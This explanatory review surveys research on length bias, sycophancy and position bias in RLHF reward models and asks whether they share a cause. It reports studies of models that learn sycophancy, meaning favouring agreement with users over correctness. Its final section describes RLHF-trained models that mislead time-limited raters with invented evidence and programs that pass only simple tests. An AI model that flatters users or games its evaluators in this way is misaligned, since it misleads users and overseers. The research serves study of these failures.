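# Whether length bias, sycophancy and position bias in reward models share a cause

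## Reward models, their three biases, and what a shared cause would mean

A reward model scores how good a response to a prompt is. Developers train it on judgements about which of two responses is better, then use its scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that shapes the tone, length and format of an assistant's answers. Reward models also respond to things that should not count, and may score an answer higher because it is long (length bias), because it agrees with the user (sycophancy), or because of where the chosen option appeared in a list (position bias). Researchers have mostly measured and corrected these biases one at a time. If the biases share a cause, a developer who found it could address it once instead of needing a separate remedy for each.

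### From preference labels to a trained policy

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks RLHF into three steps. Developers start with a base model, a language model that has learned to continue text, and train it to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores higher.

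Preference data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one preferred by a rater, who can be a person or another model. Typically the rater reads the two responses side by side and rates them on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers usually keep only which response the rater preferred and discard how strongly. The preferred response may not be correct, because both may be wrong. In long conversations, the person who writes the prompts generally has to pick the responses too, because the conversation can't continue until one is picked. People therefore end up grading replies to their own opinions.

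Developers can label some pairs without a rater, for example by pairing a correct solution to a maths problem with an incorrect one and marking the correct one as preferred. Human labels are expensive, and Lambert notes that many teams use model raters or existing reward models instead. A flaw in one popular dataset or reward model can therefore appear in many systems.

The standard product of this data is a scalar reward model, which reads one prompt and one response and returns one number. To build it, developers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the last token into a score. The labels compare two responses while the model scores one at a time, so something has to connect the two. That link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each response a hidden strength and sets its chance of winning to its share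 of the combined strength. If the strength of a response is e raised to its score r, the formula becomes

P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2))

where x is the prompt, y1 and y2 are the responses, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the leader 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the model to make −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) as small as possible on average over the pairs.

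This loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so the absolute level of a score carries no information. The label is the only information about quality in the loss, so the model can lower the loss by using any property of a response that helps predict the label, whether or not that property makes the response good.

The policy then trains on the scores. The usual objective rewards high scores and penalises drift from a reference model, typically the policy before this stage. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal solution, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(r/β). Here r is the response's score and β sets the strength of the drift penalty. A simpler method, best-of-N, leaves the policy unchanged, samples N responses and keeps the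 one with the highest score.

### The three biases, and two kinds of position bias

Length bias is the effect of a response's length on its score when correctness and content stay fixed. It can favour longer or shorter responses. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, test for it with school maths problems. They take a correct solution, have a language model rewrite it at about three times the length, and compare each version with an incorrect solution. Both versions are correct, so both should beat the incorrect one equally often. A reward model that scores the concise version above the incorrect solution but the padded version below it has a bias against length.

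Sycophancy is favouring responses that agree with or validate the user over responses that are correct or candid. Suppose a user asks which planet is the largest and adds, "I think the answer is Saturn." A sycophantic reward model scores "The answer is Saturn" above "The answer is Jupiter", even though it ranks them correctly when the user gives no opinion. To separate sycophancy from ignorance, Fein and colleagues keep only questions whose answers the reward model ranks correctly without the user's suggestion. Some researchers also use the word for excessive praise or uncritical emotional support. Under any of these definitions, sycophancy is harder to isolate than length, which can be measured without the prompt, because the same sentence can be a correct reply to one user and a sycophantic reply to another.

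Position bias covers two effects. In option-order bias, the score depends on where the chosen option appears in a list in the prompt. For example, moving the right answer to a four-option question from A to D might make the reward model rank a wrong answer above it. In candidate-order bias, the order of the responses affects the verdicts of raters and of pairwise judges, which are models that read two responses together and output which is better. If a judge picks the first of two essays, then picks the other when they are swapped, its verdict depended on their order. *J1* (2025), a study of how to train such judges, counts these cases as "verdict flips".

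A scalar reward model can have option-order bias but cannot have candidate-order bias, because its input holds only one response. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade formal mathematical proofs, makes the same distinction. Scoring proofs one at a time is immune to their order, while most of the pairwise judges it covers favour whichever proof comes first. Order can still matter in other ways when responses are scored singly. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines judges that grade with a written rubric, and finds that reordering the rubric changes which response ranks first for roughly a quarter of prompts. That effect is closer to option-order bias, since the rubric is part of the instructions.

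Candidate-order bias among raters can still affect a scalar model indirectly. If raters tend to prefer the response on the left, the effect depends on how the developer assigns sides. When the sides are shuffled, position is unrelated to the text, so the model can't learn the preference. The preference only adds noise, which pulls win rates towards 50% and shrinks the fitted score gaps. When one system's responses are always on the left, the model learns to score that system's style higher.

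### How a tilt in the labels becomes a reward

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that are equally good and differ only in length, and pick the longer one 60% of the time. The best-fitting reward model has to predict 60%, so the score difference d must satisfy sigmoid(d) = 0.6, which gives d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This is the bonus the longer answer gets for length alone. At a 50% win rate the bonus would be zero, and at 75% it would be ln 3, about 1.10. More data would not remove the bonus, only estimate it more precisely. Even a bonus of 0.41 can have a large effect on the policy. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy would favour the longer of two answers that began equally likely by about 58 to 1.

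The same arithmetic applies to agreement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. They pair responses that endorse the belief with responses that correct it, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsing response across pairs. They prove that, when the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters accurately, the reward model scores endorsing responses higher on average exactly when the mean log-odds is positive.

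The average log-odds can favour one kind of response while the win rate favours the other. Suppose that in nine of ten pairs the endorsing response wins 60% of the time, which adds 0.41 each, and that in the tenth it is so plainly wrong that it wins 2% of the time, which subtracts 3.89. Endorsing responses win 54% of comparisons overall, but the log-odds sum to slightly below zero, so the reward model favours correction on average. A count of how often raters choose longer or more agreeable answers is therefore only a rough guide to the bias that a model will learn from those choices.

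Length in the 60% example is a spurious feature because it predicts the label without making the response good. Lamparth and colleagues give a more exact definition, in which a feature is spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the response's other features are known. Although this is easy to apply to invented examples, it is hard to apply to real data, where longer answers often contain more useful material and some of the preference for length is justified.

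### Candidate causes

The most familiar explanation is rater shortcuts, in which a rater judges a response by a cue that is easy to see instead of checking its quality. For example, a rater can see a response's length at a glance, but checking a proof takes effort. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may favor agreement because it feels more supportive of the user, or because the rater shares the user's mistake and marks the correction as wrong. They conjecture that sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. Replacing human raters with models does not obviously solve the problem. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits an interpretable reward model to the preferences of a language model guided by a written constitution. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was still positive.

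Correlations in the data can also arise without any rater taking a shortcut. If preferred responses mostly come from a stronger model that writes more, length will predict the label even when every label is right. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), on reward models for images and text, treats length as the clearest example of a shortcut that a dataset makes available. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) deliberately creates a correlation for agreement by tying the phrase "Yes, you are right" to correct answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares the strength of correlations in the data with the strength of the resulting biases, and warns that a reward model may amplify a modest correlation into a much stronger preference.

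A third possibility is that the reward model had the bias before it was trained on preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trains reward models on different base models while controlling the source and quantity of preference data, and finds that differences in values between the base models persist. The paper studies values rather than length bias or sycophancy, so it shows only that inheritance can happen. Option-order bias looks like a good candidate for inheritance. Fein and colleagues point out that reward models rarely train on multiple-choice questions, so preference data is unlikely to teach them to favour option A, whereas ordinary language models are well known for favouring options by position.

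The last candidate cause is the architecture or the input format. Whatever the labels are, a pairwise judge has to process one response before the other, and one item in a list has to come first.

Each candidate makes a different prediction about what happens when an experimenter removes it and leaves the rest alone.

| Candidate cause | How to remove it | What should happen to a bias that it drives |
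|---|---|---|
| Rater shortcuts | Relabel the same pairs with raters who check quality | The bias shrinks in the labels, and in a reward model fitted to them |
| Correlations in the data | Balance the pairs so that the feature no longer predicts the label | The bias shrinks for the balanced feature, and for others only as far as they overlap with it |
| Traits of the base model | Fit the same data on a different base model | The bias changes size or direction although the labels have not changed |
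| Architecture or input format | Score responses singly, or average over orders | The effect of order disappears, while length bias and sycophancy remain |

The candidate causes overlap. A rater shortcut produces a correlation in the data, so balancing the data can remove a bias that began with raters, but balancing alone cannot show where the correlation came from. The base model can also influence which correlation a reward model picks up. When long, agreeable and correct answers tend to be the same answers, a preference for any of these features could explain the labels equally well, and Lamparth and colleagues stress that more data of the same sort does not remove this ambiguity. A bias may then need both the correlation and a base model that readily represents the feature.

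### The same kind of cause, or the same particular cause

The three biases could share a cause in two senses. They could have the same kind of cause, in that each is a learned spurious feature. They could also have the same particular cause, such as hurried raters, and removing it would shrink all three. Biases with the same kind of cause can still come from different sources, so if a general remedy for spurious features reduced all three, that would not show that they have a single source.

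A single fix that reduces two biases does not show that they share a cause. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the parts of a reward model's internal representation that should determine the score from the parts that should not, and reduces sensitivity to both length and sycophancy. This result is consistent with the two biases being the same kind of problem, but the method would work equally well if length bias came from how developers assembled the comparison pairs and sycophancy came from raters who liked being agreed with.

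To support the stronger claim, an experimenter would have to change one source, hold the others fixed, and see length bias, sycophancy and position bias all fall. The biases might also share causes only in part. For example, length bias and sycophancy might both come partly from raters, while position bias comes from the base model. A single bias can also have several causes, so the useful measure is how much of each bias the change removes.

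A correlation between the biases cannot replace that experiment. Reward models with a strong length bias might also tend to be sycophantic because both biases came from the same raters. Or they might be weaker models, whose scores track correctness so poorly that any cue can change which response scores higher. Length and sycophancy may also occur together in the responses, in which case rewarding one also rewards the other.

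Lamparth and colleagues found a link of this last sort in 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They included only posts whose writers other users had judged at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for the model and the post. When the researchers instead measured sycophancy with a separate yes-or-no verdict from each model, the association with length was small and statistically uncertain. The finding is observational, so it does not show that agreeing makes a response shorter, but it does show how a correlation could mislead. On these responses, a reward model that rewarded length and ignored agreement would tend to score endorsing answers lower, and so would appear to penalise sycophancy.

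The lack of a correlation would not rule out a shared cause either. Developers have corrected for length so heavily that several recent reward models now penalise verbose answers. Fein and colleagues link this reversal to training data curated against verbosity. If length bias and sycophancy both originally came from the same raters, correcting only for length would have hidden the correlation between them.

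Correcting one bias in the finished scores and checking whether the others change does not help show whether they share a cause. A common correction estimates how strongly the reward depends on length and subtracts the estimated effect. Lamparth and colleagues prove that, in the simplest linear version, the measured dependence on every other feature stays the same on the data used to make the estimate. This follows from the algebra, so it would hold whether the biases had one cause or three.

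## How balancing the preference data changes length bias

If length bias comes from a correlation in the data, it should shrink when developers balance the pairs so that length no longer predicts the label. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran the first thorough test of this in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained scalar reward models from LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, on three datasets labelled in different ways. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange, with the more upvoted answer labelled as preferred. RLCD uses no raters. Instead, a language model writes both replies, and the prompt for the rejected one asks for something unhelpful.

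### What balancing did

The longer response was preferred in 55.7% of pairs on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. These skews are modest. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 55.7% win rate corresponds to a bonus of only about 0.23 points for the longer response.

Even so, the scores followed length closely. The researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt and computed the correlation between length and reward within each set. On WebGPT it averaged 0.72, so length accounted for roughly half of the variation in score. A small bonus for length can produce a correlation this strong if the reward model has learned little else. That seems to be true of the WebGPT model, which agreed with only 61.5% of held-out labels.

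Reinforcement learning then turned the preference into much longer answers. On WebGPT, the policy's average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word pieces), and only 2% of the gain in reward came from better scores among answers of similar length. A policy trained on length alone, with no reward model, did almost as well. Simulated raters preferred its answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the reward model.

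To balance a dataset, Singhal and colleagues sorted the preference pairs into 10-token bins by length difference. If, for example, the preferred answer was 20 tokens longer more often than it was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped pairs in which it was longer until the counts matched. They then trained a new reward model on the remaining pairs.

| Dataset | Longer response preferred | Length-reward correlation: standard, balanced | Accuracy: standard, balanced |
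|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72, −0.13 | 61.5%, 52.6% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55, −0.09 | 70%, 61.9% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67, 0.62 | 80%, 73.1% |

After the preference data was balanced, the correlation between length and reward disappeared and even reversed slightly on WebGPT and Stack, but it barely changed on RLCD. The reward models' accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points on all three datasets, though lower accuracy did not always mean a worse policy. On Stack, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257, and simulated raters preferred its answers to the standard policy's 57% of the time. On RLCD, they preferred the balanced policy's answers only 44% of the time.

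### Why RLCD kept its bias

To look for an explanation, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward models' scores for the preferred and rejected responses in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero. Where it was large, it correlated with length, and when a model strongly favoured the rejected response, that response was nearly always the longer one. They concluded that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer response is preferred, may dominate training. Balancing would not fix this, because it equalises how many pairs favour longer and shorter responses but not how easy those pairs are to learn from.

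This account does not explain why RLCD differs from the other two. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, where balancing worked. The researchers also tried keeping only the pairs on which the model had low confidence, about half of each dataset. If easy pairs were the main problem, removing them should have helped a lot, but the correlation stayed at 0.67 on WebGPT and 0.57 on RLCD.

The way RLCD was made may also explain the remaining correlation of 0.62. Because the rejected replies come from a prompt that asks for unhelpfulness, they probably differ from the preferred ones in detail and in willingness to answer. A reward model can learn those differences from balanced pairs, which would fit with its accuracy staying at 73.1%. But the researchers measured the correlation on fresh samples, where the more detailed reply is usually also longer. Some of the correlation would then come from a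 preference for detail rather than for length itself. Testing this would require replies with the same content at different lengths.

Another change to the data had a more even effect. The researchers added 25% more pairs, in which a response to the prompt was preferred to a response to an unrelated prompt. The correlation fell to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD, with no loss of accuracy. This suggests that the reward models relied on length partly because they had learned so little about whether a response fits its prompt. But the evidence is not clean, because the preferred responses in the added pairs had lost their original comparisons. Such responses tend to be slightly shorter, so the new pairs also offset some of the skew.

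### Why accuracy fell

Part of the drop in accuracy occurs because the held-out labels have the same length skew as the training labels, so a reward model that ignores length loses a cue that still predicts the labels. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer answer would be right 55.7% of the time, compared with 52.6% for the balanced reward model. Balancing also shrinks the training set. Given the skews above, it can keep at most about 89% of WebGPT's pairs and about 74% of RLCD's.

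Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, repeated the WebGPT experiment with Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on LLaMA. Balancing lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 59.1%, a smaller drop than in the original experiment. It cut the reward model's error rate from 64% to 37% when the shorter answer had won, but raised it from 19% to 44% when the longer answer had won. Overall accuracy fell because longer answers win more often.

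They argue that some of this loss reflects a real drop in quality, because the right length depends on the prompt. A request to explain something as if to a five-year-old calls for a long answer, while a question about what gives garlic its spice needs only a short one. Their own reward model scores quality and length separately, and a third component weights the length score according to the prompt. The model reached 63.2% accuracy with almost no overall correlation between reward and length.

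The evidence that prompts differ in this way is weaker than the paper's terminology suggests. Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" whenever the preferred response was not the shorter one. This definition depends on the label, not on the prompt, so a pair counts as length-sensitive even if someone carelessly chose a padded answer. A separate check on four categories of forum questions, including cooking and legal advice, gives better support. Human ratings correlated with length to different degrees across the categories, and the paper's reward model matched this variation in its reliance on length more closely than the alternatives did.

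Longer answers may also win because they contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, using GPT-4 as a pairwise judge to compare its ordinary answers with altered versions. Answers that covered more of the relevant points won. Answers pasted three times, which added length but no information, won less than half the time. Concise answers and answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost.

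Human raters showed a similar preference, choosing detailed answers over a fixed set of reference answers 61.6% of the time and concise answers 10.8% of the time. When Hu and colleagues matched the references to each answer's length, the figures were 56.0% and 29.6%, so the gap shrank by about half. A preference for added information does not count as length bias, even though it raises the correlation between length and reward. The repeated-text result is for GPT-4 and may not carry over to scalar reward models. Ten scalar reward models also scored detailed answers above concise ones on average, but those answers differed in both length and information.

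This is a problem for balancing, which treats useful detail and padding alike. More recently, Kim, Oh and Lee instead generated extra pairs designed to separate content quality from verbosity (*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*).

### Separating length from quality inside the model

A developer can also keep all the pairs and change the reward model. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) trains two reward models together and combines their outputs to predict each label. The main model has 7 billion parameters. The other, the "bias-only expert", has 560 million, a higher learning rate and random noise added to its input, all of which should limit it to crude patterns such as length. If the small model already predicts a label correctly, learning the same pattern in the main model would barely improve the combined prediction. After training, the developer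 uses only the main model.

The method only partly reduced length bias. On a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, the rank correlation between length and reward fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for one base model, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for another.

The bias-only expert may also have learned much more than length. At the largest model size tested, it reached 66.7% accuracy, close to the main model's 67.5%. Length alone could hardly explain this, since preferred replies in the Anthropic data average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*). If the expert also learned quality, discarding it may remove some of what the main model should have learned.

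Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, use one model with two outputs, a quality score and a length score. Training pushes it towards three goals at once:

- The sum of the two scores should predict the preference labels.
- The length score should correlate with the number of tokens as strongly as possible, and the quality score should not correlate with it at all.
- The weights that produce the two scores should be at right angles, so that they draw on different parts of the model's internal representation.

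Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score. On held-out conversations, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%.

The paper's breakdown by pair suggests that some length bias remains. Accuracy was 82.4% when the preferred response was the longer one but only 45.4% when it was the shorter one, which is better than the standard reward model's 39.3% but still worse than guessing. This is possibly because the training penalty applies to the correlation between score and length across a batch of responses to many prompts. That correlation can be zero while the score still follows length among responses to the same prompt, which are the comparisons that matter for a policy.

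In later tests of ODIN, Bu and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy. On WebGPT it lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 57.9%, slightly more than balancing did. With the larger Vicuna-13B as the base model, accuracy fell by a similar amount and the correlation hardly changed, from 0.27 to 0.23. On a set of Anthropic dialogues, however, the correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.23 with almost no loss of accuracy. A developer can't assume from one dataset that the method will preserve accuracy on another.

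### Length bias from the training objective

Length bias can also come from the loss function, whatever the labels are. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference data without a separate reward model. It takes the formula for the ideal policy and solves it for r, up to a constant for each prompt. The result is an implicit reward, and because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, the implicit reward is a sum too:

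r(x,y) = β × Σ log [π(token) / π_ref(token)]

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and each probability depends on the prompt and the earlier tokens. Suppose training has made every token 2% more likely than under the reference model, and β is 0.1. A 100-token response has an implicit reward of about 0.2 and a 200-token response about 0.4, though the reward per token is the same. If training had made every token less likely, the longer response would have the lower reward.

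Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that this makes DPO overestimate the reward gap when the preferred response is longer and underestimate it when it is shorter. In their account, pairs with a longer preferred response then contribute more to training, and the policy becomes verbose. The gradient only partly supports this last step. A longer response adds more terms to the update, but DPO also gives each pair less weight as its reward gap grows, which has the opposite effect.

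One remedy is to sample the same number of tokens from both responses before adding up the per-token terms in the loss, which reportedly makes answers less verbose. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the loss treats the extra tokens of a longer response and reports outputs 10% to 40% shorter. Neither result proves that the sum caused the verbosity, because a change to the loss could shorten answers even if the original problem was in the labels.

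Park and colleagues ran DPO on the Anthropic dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. Both datasets are only slightly skewed towards longer responses, yet the policies wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's own responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in reward on answers that the policy generated. Checking the preference data alone would therefore not have revealed the dependence on length.

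Arithmetic explains part of that pattern. When a policy generates a token, the expected log-ratio between its own probability and the reference model's is never negative, so a longer answer tends to accumulate more implicit reward even if nothing in the data favoured length. But this doesn't explain why the answers became so long. A scalar reward model doesn't sum over tokens, yet when Singhal and colleagues compared the two methods on three datasets, reinforcement learning with a scalar reward model lengthened answers more than DPO did. On WebGPT, answers averaged 230 tokens with reinforcement learning and 164 with DPO.

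### How much of length bias the data explains

The effect of balancing the preference data varies by dataset. Balancing removed all of the measured correlation between length and reward on WebGPT and Stack, but about 7% on RLCD. Bu and colleagues found that it removed about half on the Anthropic dialogues. Some of this correlation reflects useful detail in longer responses, so these figures don't directly measure the reduction in length bias.

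The preference data can also determine whether a reward model favours longer or shorter answers. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, where a short refusal is often the safest reply. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and reinforcement learning against it did not make answers longer. Careful curation could also lead a reward model to favour shorter answers, which fits with several recent reward models penalising verbosity.

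The labels explain only part of the length bias, and the base model also seems to affect how much of their skew a reward model picks up. Using the same WebGPT data and standard training, Bu and colleagues found correlations of 0.51 with Vicuna-7B, 0.44 with LLaMA-3-8B and 0.27 with Vicuna-13B.

RLCD has the largest skew of the three datasets, and its labels come from how a developer generated the pairs, not from raters. Asking raters to check answers more carefully might help on WebGPT, but it could not change RLCD's labels.

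None of these experiments measured sycophancy or position bias, so we don't know whether balancing the data changed how sycophantic the reward models were. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair in both orders, and Park and colleagues randomised the order, but only to control for its effect. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar gap when they reviewed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias instead of shifting the pressure to another bias.

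The method of Shen and colleagues is worth testing for an effect on sycophancy, because it does not target length specifically. The small model should learn any easy cue in place of the main model, so if agreement with the user is one, sycophancy in the main model should fall as well. ODIN and length balancing target the token count directly, so they should affect sycophancy only to the extent that agreement and length are correlated in the data. The sum over tokens in DPO is the only cause here that clearly affects length bias alone, since agreeing with a user or reordering a list of options does not in itself add terms to the sum.

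## What human raters reward when users state a view

Balancing a dataset can show that a reward model learned length bias from the labels, but not why raters preferred longer answers. Researchers have studied raters' choices more directly for sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined what predicts human preference labels and how often people choose a persuasive falsehood over a correction.

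### Agreement as a predictor of preference

The researchers took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a set of Anthropic dialogues in which crowdworkers chose the better of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on about two dozen features, such as which was more truthful, more concise or a better match for the user's beliefs. Each feature took the value +1 if the first reply had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 for a tie. A logistic regression then predicted the human choice:

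P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α1φ1 + α2φ2 + …)

Here φ1 is the value of the first feature, α1 is its weight, and so on. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score difference calculated from named features. The method pulled every weight towards zero, so a feature could get a sizeable weight only if the data supported it. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out labels correctly, close to the roughly 72% that a 52-billion-parameter reward model achieved after training on the same data.

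No single feature had a large effect. With the other features equal, the most influential ones raised a reply's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, equivalent to a bonus of about 0.24 points. This is almost the same as the length bonus implied by the labels in WebGPT. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone sometimes ranked higher when the researchers dropped part of the data or one of the features. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win, so these raters did not reward agreement alone.

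The agreement feature is broader than sycophancy. GPT-4 judged which reply agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". Agreement in this sense would include giving vegetarian recipes to someone who asked for them. Part of the weight on this feature probably comes from raters rewarding replies that did what the user wanted.

### Choosing between a falsehood and a correction

The second experiment used 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the Sun looks yellow from space. In each prompt, a user stated one of them and asked for a comment. To produce strong sycophantic replies, Sharma and colleagues told a language model to defend the misconception persuasively, sampled 4,096 attempts and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They then compared these replies with two kinds of correction.

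The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023, scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A preference for length or detail, rather than sycophancy, could explain much of this gap, because the bare corrections were single sentences like "I don't think that's right" and the sycophantic replies were full paragraphs. When the correction was also a paragraph and explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored it higher. On the hardest misconceptions, though, it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

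Crowdworkers compared the sycophantic replies with the explained corrections, and five people judged each pair. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers measured difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true.

These crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, and the researchers had told them not to check facts elsewhere. The experiment therefore tests whether people can recognise a false argument, and provides little evidence about whether they like to be agreed with. To learn whether they do, it helps to look at ordinary preference data and separate claims that deserve agreement from those that don't.

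### Agreement in newer preference data

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers played the user. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users who compare two models, and Community Alignment collects choices from people in five countries to study differences in values. The researchers used a language model to rate how far each response agreed with the user's claim, from a strong challenge to explicit validation, and to judge whether the claim was valid. Its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched human experts' about 92% of the time.

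| Dataset | Preferred response was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak, and in many pairs the two responses agreed with the user equally. Excluding those ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The 59% figure is similar to the length skew in Stack, which was enough to make a reward model's scores follow length. The preference for agreement could therefore also matter after training.

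Much of raters' preference for agreement is legitimate. In HH-RLHF, preferred responses were more agreeable than rejected ones when the user had made a valid factual claim, and the gap was wider than for most kinds of doubtful claim. A reward model trained on such data could still learn the simpler rule that agreement is good, and apply it when the user is wrong. The sycophancy would then come from a correlation in the data, even though the raters had mostly judged well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest reweighting the data so that training does not favor agreement when the user needs correcting.

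### Whether length and agreement predict labels separately

The agreement figures above do not control for length, so a preference for longer replies could explain some of them. The regression by Sharma and colleagues partly addresses this by including features for how concise and how thorough a reply is, but it does not include word count. Length probably explains little of the result in HH-RLHF, where preferred replies are only slightly longer on average.

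Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, controlled for word count in seven preference datasets. To find features without choosing them in advance, they converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learned 32 features and expressed each difference as a combination of a few of them. They used a language model to describe each feature in words and a logistic regression to estimate its effect on the preference label, holding the difference in word count constant.

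In Community Alignment, responses that framed things optimistically and left out criticism had a win rate 12 percentage points higher at the same length. Its raters also disliked responses that took a critical stance and stressed harms, while Reddit users preferred them. This is the best evidence here that something close to agreement predicts raters' labels independently of length.

The embeddings cover only the responses, so this is not quite a measure of agreement. For example, an optimistic reply contradicts a user who has just predicted disaster. Movva and colleagues found that adding the prompt did not consistently improve their predictions, but agreement may still matter, because their linear model would have had trouble representing whether a reply matched the view in the prompt. A better test would put word count and a direct measure of agreement with the user into the same regression.

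Even a clear result from that regression would not identify the cause. A hurried rater could use length and agreement as separate cues, and the regression would then give each its own weight even though haste led the rater to rely on both.

### Whether raters miss the errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how tone affects the errors that people notice. They told language models to answer either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers, who did not see this instruction, marked whether each response contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves to estimate the true error rate.

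| Tone of the response | Errors found by crowdworkers | Errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers flagged the fewest errors in assertive responses, although these contained the most. Other raters, who scored overall quality, gave higher scores to more assertive responses, with a correlation of 0.68. The same raters preferred longer responses until the text became repetitive. The rater-shortcut account predicts this pattern.

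The problem persisted even though the instructions told the crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They may not have had enough time. The researchers paid £0.60 per pair of responses and report median earnings of over £13 an hour, so workers typically spent less than three minutes checking both responses for seven or more kinds of error.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a policy on rewards derived from such judgements. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. Reinforcement learning barely improved correctness, but it made wrong outputs more convincing. When the reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, raters accepted 70.2% of wrong answers, up from 46.7% before reinforcement learning. They accepted 47.9% of wrong programs,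 up from 29.6%.

The raters had relevant experience, earned more for correct judgements and worked at least as hard on the trained models' outputs as on those from before training. Training had made the models' mistakes harder to spot. The models supported wrong answers with invented evidence and consistent arguments, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests raters tended to use.

Giving the original raters more time may not prevent this. Wen and colleagues also trained a policy with a reward model built from evaluations that had no time limit. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted still rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, a 24-point increase, about the same as with the Arena votes. The comparison is rough because the two reward models learned from different kinds of data. A policy rewarded for actual correctness misled raters far less often when it was wrong.

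None of this shows that giving raters more time, expertise or opportunity to check facts would reduce their preferences for length and agreement together. Wen and colleagues did not vary the ability of their raters, and their prompts contained no user opinion for an answer to agree with. Sharma and colleagues barred all their crowdworkers from fact-checking, so they could not compare them with raters who were allowed to check.

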